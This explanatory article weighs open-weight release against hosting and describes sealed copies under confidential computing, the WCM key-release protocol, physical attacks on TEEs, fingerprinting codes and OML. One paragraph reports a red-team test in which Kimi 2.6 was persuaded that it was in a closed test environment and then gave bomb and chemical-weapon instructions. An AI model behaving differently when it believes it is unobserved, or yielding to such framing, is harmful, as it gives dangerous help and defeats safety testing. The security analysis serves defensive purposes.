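The two sides' best examples concern different dangers, so both can be right. A company can often fix a software flaw within days of finding it, and a good model may help it do so before an attacker can exploit the flaw. A population can't protect itself against a new virus that quickly. The balance between attack and defence may therefore favour publishing a model that is good at finding software flaws and withholding one that is good at designing biological viruses. The decision is harder for a model that is good at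 both.

The signatories also argue that openness lets more people find and repair weaknesses. A 2026 test of Moonshot's earlier open-weight model Kimi 2.6 supports the point about finding them but not the one about repairing them. CBS News reports that Mindgard spent a week getting past the model's restrictions, partly by convincing it that it was running in a closed test environment. The model then gave instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard warned Moonshot but had received no reply when CBS reported the story. Even if Moonshot repairs the fault, copies already downloaded will still have it. Mindgard's method involved interfering with the written instructions the model receives, so a similar test might have been possible without the weights.

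Both sides have money at stake. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open-weight models, and many of the other signatories rent out computers or build products on these models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so restrictions on open competitors could help it, although Amodei says protection from competition has never been his goal.

Most of the signatories' arguments concern the final release. Withholding the weights permanently harms competition and customer control, but a three-week delay hardly does. The letter is also addressed to policymakers, and a company that keeps its tests on its own servers isn't asking the government to restrict anyone. Mistral did not contradict itself by signing in July and running a hosted preview of Large 4 in October. OpenAI and Google signed too, though their leading models are closed. The signatories' point about outside scrutiny does apply to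 testing, because faults are easiest to fix before release and testers with the weights can look for them in more ways.

Amodei responds that safety tests before release should be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He thinks the results should show whether open weights add to the danger and whether developers can reduce it. He doesn't say who should hold the weights during these tests. A government institute could run the tests on its own copy of the weights or on the developer's servers.

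But his point that nobody can withdraw published weights is also a reason to avoid sending out test copies. A test before release is useful only if the developer can still decide not to publish. Take the earlier example of 20 testers, in which the chance of a leak was 37% if they all had copies and 5% if only the developer did. Suppose one tested model in ten is too dangerous to publish, and dangerous models are no more likely to leak than others. The chance that a tested model is dangerous and leaks is then 3.7% if the testers have copies and 0.5% if they don't.

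If the developer will publish the weights whatever the test results, a leak only brings the release forward by a few weeks. Mistral had already promised a release date when its preview began, so it probably expected to publish. Under its policy, DeepSeek may never release an L3 model, but a single tester with a copy could leak it anyway.

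## Handing over a sealed or marked copy instead

A developer that lets a bank run a model on the bank's own machines can still address the risk of leaks by sending a sealed or marked copy. A sealed copy is an encrypted file that should run only inside protected hardware. A marked copy runs anywhere but carries a fingerprint that identifies the bank. Both break the hosted-only rule because the bank receives a file, but the bank can keep its source code on its own premises.

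### How a sealed copy opens

A model file is easy to encrypt but harder to use once encrypted, because a machine normally needs the actual weights to calculate an answer. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but *OML* (Cheng, 2025) puts the slowdown at around 1,000 times. At that rate, an answer that normally takes 21 seconds would take almost six hours.

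The weights therefore have to exist in readable form somewhere on the bank's premises. Confidential computing is meant to keep them in a protected area that the bank can't read. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer Anthropic, the hardware has to keep that area's memory out of reach of everything else on the machine, including the operating system. It also has to disable the debugging tools that could expose a running program, and produce an attestation, which is a signed statement about which software is running.

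In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, published the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for sealed copies. The manifest is a signed document that names the encrypted weights and the conditions for unlocking them. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how the check runs, and OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, gives more detail in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. If the bank received Mistral Large 4 this way, the process would go roughly as follows.

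1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the bank the file with its manifest. The developer and a custodian, which runs the service that holds the key, have both signed the manifest. The bank can copy the file as often as it likes, since nobody can use it without the key.
2. The bank starts the approved program inside the protected area. The hardware calculates a measurement, which is a hash of the software.
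3. The program asks the custodian's key broker for the model key. The broker replies with a challenge, a random number that it will accept only once.
4. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs a report containing the challenge, the measurement and the public key. If the policy requires it, the GPU supplies evidence too.
5. The broker checks that the signature traces back to the chipmaker, that nobody has revoked the chip's certificate, that the challenge is fresh, and that the manifest lists this measurement. If anything doesn't match, it sends no key.
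6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model key with the program's public key and sends it. Only the program has the private key needed to read it. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts answering questions.

Each check is there to stop a particular trick.

| What a dishonest customer might try | What should stop it |
|---|---|
| Send an old report from an honest machine | The challenge works only once |
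| Run an altered program that saves the weights to disk | The measurement changes |
| Pass on another machine's valid report and collect the key | The key is encrypted for the machine that made the report |
| Write a more generous policy and sign it | The broker accepts only the manifest it already has on record |

Who controls the key matters as much as the cryptography, because a bank that ran the broker itself could give itself the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep the key. A cloud company's key service is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the developer's cloud account can edit the policy and decrypt the weights. A service on the developer's own machine removes that danger, but the developer has to build it securely and connect it to an outside network. The third option is to generate the key inside the protected area and never let it leave,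 which RAND effectively requires at SL4 and SL5, the top two levels of its security scale.

Limits on outgoing data do little to protect a sealed copy. The bank already has the encrypted weights and lacks only the key, which is typically 32 bytes long. The developer should therefore use a different key for each customer, so that one stolen key doesn't open every customer's copy.

The measurement shows which program is running, but not whether it is safe. If the approved software contains a function for exporting weights, the broker will still release the key to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want everyone involved to be able to read the program's source code. They also want a build process that gives the same result every time, so that each party can compile the code itself and compare its copy with the one in use. Otherwise, whoever builds the program could add something that isn't in the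 published code.

### Renewal and withdrawal

Under WCM, the program has to renew its permission at set intervals after the first key release. If it misses a renewal, it must stop answering and wipe its key. To withdraw the model, the developer has the broker refuse the next renewal.

A short interval gives the developer more control but makes the bank more dependent on the broker. The table assumes a three-week test in which the program renews only at the deadline.

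| Renewal interval | Renewals during the test | Longest use after withdrawal | Chance that a 12-hour broker outage interrupts the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 504 | 1 hour | 100% |
| 1 day | 21 | 1 day | 50% |
| 1 week | 3 | 1 week | 7% |

A machine with no outside connection can't contact the broker. The developer could give it permission until a fixed date, but then couldn't withdraw the model early. The program would also need a clock that the bank can't turn back.

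Wiping the key isn't enough either, because the decrypted weights are still in memory. Siddique warns that changing a setting in a Python program doesn't prove a production machine has erased anything. The company running the model has to connect the renewal rule to the software that serves the answers and test that the two work together.

### What the public demonstration tested

OPAQUE says it ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and, separately, on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. But Pogorelec reports that the demonstration anyone can download only runs the broker and the model's program together in one ordinary Python process, with invented attestation evidence and a placeholder key.

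Siddique tried the demonstration with two requests. The broker released the placeholder key for the first, which contained an approved measurement, and refused the second because its measurement wasn't on the manifest's list. The demonstration used no protected hardware and didn't load any weights.

The software passes all 91 checks in the public test suite, which cover the manifest's signatures, key release, renewal and models derived from the original. But the suite uses made-up certificates for the processors and skips the cryptographic checks on GPUs. Passing therefore shows only that the rules work as written when the evidence is genuine. To find out whether a particular bank's server can keep the weights secret, a developer has to test that server.

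Siddique calls the suite a self-test by OPAQUE's own reference software, not an independent certification, and the standard hasn't reached version 1.0. This is normal for a standard a few weeks old, but it means the main evidence that WCM works on real chips comes from the company that wants to sell it. OPAQUE had launched a commercial platform for confidential AI three months earlier (OPAQUE, 2026).

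### Physical attacks and the chipmakers' replies

A sealed copy sits on a machine that the customer owns and can physically open. The hardware protects the copy less well against someone with that access than against someone who reaches the machine over a network.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum blockchain researchers, describes TEE.fail, an attack disclosed on 28 October 2025 in which someone with physical access to a server tampers with the connection between its processor and memory. The attack took about 15 minutes, and it affects every Intel server processor that offers TDX, Intel's version of a protected area. The attackers forged an attestation report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

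Forged reports are worse for a key broker than a leak from one machine's memory. A customer who can forge them could report the approved measurement while running any software, and the broker would send the key. Pogorelec points out that a valid signature can't show whether the signing key is still inside the chip or an attacker has extracted it. OPAQUE refers its users to the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

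Intel replied that its protection isn't designed to withstand such attacks, and an update to the processor's internal code can't fix the memory encryption. AMD also considers them out of scope and plans no firmware updates. These replies are consistent with what the companies promise, but they leave valuable weights exposed to these attacks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's SL4 and SL5 require protected hardware to resist physical attacks. A server in a customer's own building therefore shouldn't count as meeting either level if it relies on these chips alone.

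Sealing is still useful against less determined people. The employee who posted Miqu would have had only an encrypted file to upload, and an over-enthusiastic user is unlikely to rewire a server, though a competitor or a government might. The developer could make rewiring harder by requiring the machine to sit in a locked data centre run by a third party, but then the customer's text has to leave the customer's premises after all.

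### Google's sealed Gemini

Google seems to be the clearest example of a leading developer that sends out sealed copies. Customers can run its Gemini models in their own data centres on Google Distributed Cloud, the on-premises version of Google's cloud. Google Cloud presents this as a way to reach organisations that have to keep their data on their own premises. According to NVIDIA, confidential computing on its Blackwell chips hides customers' prompts and fine-tuning data and lets the model's owner guard against unauthorised access. Dell, which sells the servers, says the model and data stay encrypted from the system's memory to the GPU's memory.

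Cirrascale (2026), a smaller cloud company, began offering Gemini in its own data centres in April. In *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, a republished VentureBeat article, Cirrascale spokesman Driggers stresses that Google doesn't own the hardware and that this is the full model. The article claims that the model vanishes if somebody unplugs the server. That would make sense if the readable weights exist only in memory, which loses its contents without power.

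All of these companies profit from the arrangement, and none of their statements is an independent test of the seal. The statements do show that Google is willing to put one of its most valuable products on machines it doesn't control. Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs lists the same use, but it describes a design and doesn't show that Anthropic sends Claude to anyone.

Customers also want to know how much sealing slows a model down. Most of the delay should come when the machine loads the weights. At an assumed 5 GB per second, decrypting the 1.05 TB file of Large 4 would take three and a half minutes, once. After that, if the model fits in the GPUs' memory, only small amounts of text pass between processor and GPU, so encrypting this traffic shouldn't add much delay. The slowdown is greater if the machine has to keep moving weights in and out of the GPUs, or encrypt heavy traffic between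 them. The bank should measure the slowdown on its own server, because it depends on the model and the hardware.

### Hosting a model without reading the questions

The same hardware can keep the customer's data from the developer. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers but runs them in an area that its staff can't read. This follows the hosted-only rule and addresses the hospital's main worry about sending patients' letters.

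Cohere introduced encrypted inference on 16 September 2026 in Model Vault, its dedicated hosting service. According to Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, the customer's text stays encrypted until it reaches a protected area spanning the processor and the GPUs, and the answer comes back encrypted with the customer's keys. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud company can read the text or the answer, and it charges nothing extra for the feature. The lack of an extra charge suggests that the slowdown is tolerable, though Cohere may also be absorbing the cost to attract customers.

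It launched at a convenient moment. NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton had reportedly restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention policy, and OpenAI couldn't rule out that a mathematician's private research had helped its model solve part of a famous problem. In both cases, customers had to rely on the developer's account of what happened to their text.

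Intel's checking service holds the expected measurements for Model Vault and compares them with the machine's measurements at startup. Cohere's director of inference, Manoj Govindassamy, says every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for every request or only at startup. If it happens only at startup, the customer has to trust that nothing important changes while the machine is running, possibly for weeks. Cohere plans to publish the software that serves the model so outsiders can look for hidden logging. Until it does, a customer can confirm that Cohere is running the expected program but won't know everything it does.

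Even then, the customer has only moved most of its trust from Cohere to Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. A cloud company employee who can touch the server is also well placed to attempt a physical attack. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* adds that protected hardware doesn't cover faults in the application itself, attacks that take the service offline, or storage and networks outside the protected area. The hospital's letters could still leak from its own record system, for example.

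As with zero retention, the developer gives up some of its monitoring for misuse. It could run its filters inside the protected area and send out only an alarm, but staff couldn't read the conversation to check whether the alarm was false. A developer may accept this for a hospital it has vetted but not for an unknown customer who signs up with a credit card.

### Private hardware for audits

An auditor has more to gain from this arrangement than most customers. The auditor could check the attestation report, then encrypt the test questions so that the approved program can read them but the developer can't.

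The auditor also wants to know which model is answering. A standard attestation may not show this, because the attested program can be a general-purpose one that loads many different models, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend. Its measurement would be the same whichever model it loaded. The designers can fix this by having the program hash the weights after loading them and include the hash in the signed report. If customers' reports contain the same hash as the auditor's, the customers are getting the weights that the auditor tested. Filters and settings need a hash as well, since changing them can alter the answers even if the weights stay the same.

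White-box tests are harder to arrange. Suppose the auditor brings a secret probe that uses the model's activations to detect whether the model has noticed a fault in each of 10,000 pieces of code. The developer can't read the probe, so it doesn't know whether the probe is leaking weights. It could limit the output to one yes or no per piece of code, or 1,250 bytes in total. That is too little to leak the weights, but a malicious probe that could read the key that decrypts them could encode the key in 256 of its answers. The auditor's program should therefore run in a separate protected area that receives activations and never holds the key.

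### Five marks for 32 recipients

A marked copy needs no special hardware. Before sending out a model, the developer makes small changes that are different for each recipient, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. Miqu's watermark may have identified the source of that leak.

The simplest system uses binary marks, which have two possible values. For example, the developer could train each recipient's copy of the model to answer a nonsense question with either "amber" or "violet". Five such questions give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, enough for 32 recipients. With *m* marks, the developer can distinguish up to 2ᵐ recipients, so ten marks are enough for more than 1,000.

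This works well if one recipient leaks its copy unchanged. It fails badly if two recipients compare their copies. Suppose the developer has given out all 32 combinations, including these four:

| Recipient | Mark 1 | Mark 2 | Mark 3 | Mark 4 | Mark 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hospital | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Insurer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| University | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

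Engineers at the bank and the hospital compare their copies and find that they differ at marks 3 and 4. They can't find the other marks this way, because their copies agree there. But they can set marks 3 and 4 to 0 and post the result. The developer then reads 00001 and accuses the insurer. If they set both to 1 instead, the developer accuses the university.

### Codes that survive comparison

The developer can respond by adding more marks and setting them at random. Suppose each copy has 200 marks and the developer sets each one by tossing a coin. An innocent recipient's marks will match a leaked copy's in about 100 places by chance.

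Two colluding recipients can't both get down to 100 matches. Their copies agree at about 100 marks, which they can't find, so the leaked copy matches both of them there. At each of the other 100 or so marks, the leaked copy matches one of them. However they mix their copies, they have about 300 matches between them, so at least one has about 150 or more. If the developer accuses only recipients with at least 130 matches, it will almost always catch one of the pair. The chance that any of the 30 innocent recipients reaches 130 is about 1 in 2,500.

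Three colluders can beat this code by choosing, wherever their copies differ, the value that only one of them has. All three copies agree at about a quarter of the marks, and each of those marks gives three matches, one per colluder. Each of the other marks gives one match. The total is about 300 matches, or 100 per colluder, which is the same number an innocent recipient would have.

Tardos codes, named after the mathematician Gábor Tardos, solve this by making some marks rare. If only a fraction *p* of recipients have a 1 at some mark and the leaked copy has a 1 there, somebody in the group must have had it. The developer then adds

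√((1 − *p*)/*p*)

to the score of each recipient with a 1, and subtracts

√(*p*/(1 − *p*))

from the score of each recipient with a 0. For a mark that 5% of recipients carry, that is 4.36 points up or 0.23 down. An innocent recipient's score averages zero, because the many small losses cancel out the few large gains. The colluders' combined score keeps growing as the developer adds marks, whichever values they choose.

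The number of marks a code needs grows with the square of the number of colluders it must withstand, so protecting against six takes about four times as many as protecting against three. Tardos's original code needs roughly 10,000 marks to protect against three colluders while keeping the chance of accusing any particular innocent recipient below 1 in 100,000. Later versions need fewer. All of these codes assume that colluders can't change marks on which their copies agree, but further training of a model might change those marks.

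### Fingerprints in a model's answers

A model can hold thousands of marks. Cheng reports putting 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. Each fingerprint is a secret question with an unusual answer. The researchers chose the answers from tokens ranked just below those the model was most likely to produce. They trained the model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary examples so that it would keep its other skills. Its scores on tests of general knowledge and following instructions did not measurably drop.

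These fingerprints were designed to prove who owns a model, but a developer could also use them to identify recipients by giving each one a different set. With 32 recipients, each copy could have 768 fingerprints of its own. Separate sets also make it harder to frame another recipient. The bank and the hospital could merge their copies and perhaps weaken both sets of fingerprints, but they couldn't add the insurer's because they don't know its secret questions.

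A mark is useful only if it survives what people do to leaked models. A mark stored as a tiny change to individual weights could easily disappear when quantisation rounds those weights to one of 16 values. An answer the model has been trained to give has a better chance of surviving because it depends on many weights at once. Cheng says the fingerprints persist after further fine-tuning, but that distillation and merging by several colluding users can weaken or remove them. Cheng doesn't list quantisation as an attack, though it is probably the first thing people would do with a leaked model.

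The developer can allow for some lost fingerprints when it decides how many matches prove a leak. Suppose an innocent model has a 5% chance of giving each secret answer by luck. If the developer asks it 100 of the bank's questions, it should get about five matches. If the developer requires 20, the chance of a false match is about one in ten million, or one in 300,000 if it tries all 32 recipients' sets. A leaked copy that had lost two-thirds of its fingerprints would still give about 37 matches. The 5% is an assumption, and the calculation treats the questions as independent, but an innocent model trained on similar odd material could match many of them together.

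Asking the questions also reveals them. If somebody offers the stolen model as a hosted service, the operator can record the developer's strange questions and block them next time, so each check may need new ones. At 100 questions per check, a set of 768 is enough for only seven checks. The developer also can't ask the questions if the thief only uses the model in private.

Even a perfect match shows only which copy leaked, not who leaked it. The bank's copy could have leaked from the bank, from the developer's records or during delivery. The developer should therefore treat a match as a reason to check the bank's access logs. It should also tell recipients in advance that their copies are marked, because the marks can't deter leaks if recipients don't know about them.

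### OML, a copy that asks permission

The OML (open, monetisable and loyal) proposal tries to go further than marking. It began in 2024 as a white paper for Sentient, a start-up that combines AI with cryptocurrency technology. *Reclaiming “Open AI”* (2024) aims to give users the control of running a model themselves while letting its owner charge for use and stop abuse.

Under OML, users run the model on their own machines but need the owner's permission for each input. For each question *x* from the bank, the owner issues a permission string *s*(*x*), and the model gives a good answer only when it receives both. The owner can charge for each string or refuse to issue it. The owner keeps some of the control that hosting offers, but the bank has to contact the owner for every question, so the model wouldn't work on an isolated network.

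The obvious design, a permission check in front of an ordinary model, fails because the user has the whole program and can delete the check. Cheng considers several ways to intertwine the check with the model. Obfuscation rewrites the program so that the check is hard to find, which only slows an attacker down. Homomorphic encryption gives much stronger guarantees but causes the thousandfold slowdown. Protected hardware is the sealed copy again, and still requires trusting the chipmaker. (Cheng also objects in the slides that protected GPUs aren't commercially available, but Cohere now rents them out.) A mixed design protects a few important layers with hardware or encryption and obfuscates the rest.

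No version can be perfect, because an attacker who has the program and can buy unlimited permitted answers can eventually use them to reconstruct what the model does. Owners would therefore have to cap the number of permissions they sell to each user, much as a hosted service sets quotas to slow distillation.

OML 1.0, as Cheng calls it, drops the permission requirement. The owner sends out a fingerprinted copy, the recipient promises to report and pay for its use, and the owner checks for cheating. The fingerprints can expose a recipient who cheats, but Cheng concedes that the owner can't take the model back. For a customer test, the working version of OML is therefore a marked copy with a payment scheme.

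### Sealing, marking and hosting compared

| | Hosting | Sealed copy | Marked copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer receives | Answers | An encrypted file that approved hardware can open | Usable weights |
| What a careless employee could leak | An access key or saved answers | A file that is useless without its key | The model |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | At once | At the next renewal, if the seal holds | No |
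| Who can read the prompts | Customer and developer, unless the developer seals its own servers | Customer | Customer |
| Can the customer study the internals? | Only with the developer's help | Only through approved software | Yes |
| Does it work on an isolated network? | No | Yes, but without online renewal | Yes |
| Main weakness | The developer's own security | Physical attacks and faults in the approved program | It acts only after the leak |

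Sealing a copy is meant to prevent a leak, while marking it discourages people from leaking it and may identify the source afterwards. If the developer hosts the model instead, the customer has no copy to guard. With all three methods, the customer can still save the model's answers and train another model on them.

The earlier example of 20 customers gives a rough idea of the difference. Each customer had a 2% chance of leaking an ordinary copy, and the developer had a 5% chance of losing its own. Suppose, as a guess, that sealing stops nine leaks in ten and that fear of being caught stops half.

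| What the 20 customers receive | Each customer's chance of leaking | Total chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copy | 2% | 37% |
| Marked copy | 1% | 22% |
| Sealed copy | 0.2% | 9% |
| Sealed and marked copy | 0.1% | 7% |
| No copy (hosting) | 0% | 5% |

If the guess about sealing is right, a sealed copy gets most of the benefit of hosting. But the 20 seals can all fail for the same reason. If somebody published an easy attack on the processor that every customer used, sealing might stop almost nothing, and the total would rise from 9% back towards 37%. The developer could have the broker refuse further renewals, but that wouldn't help with a customer who had already copied out the weights. Marks inside the weights would still give the developer a chance of finding out whose copy it was.
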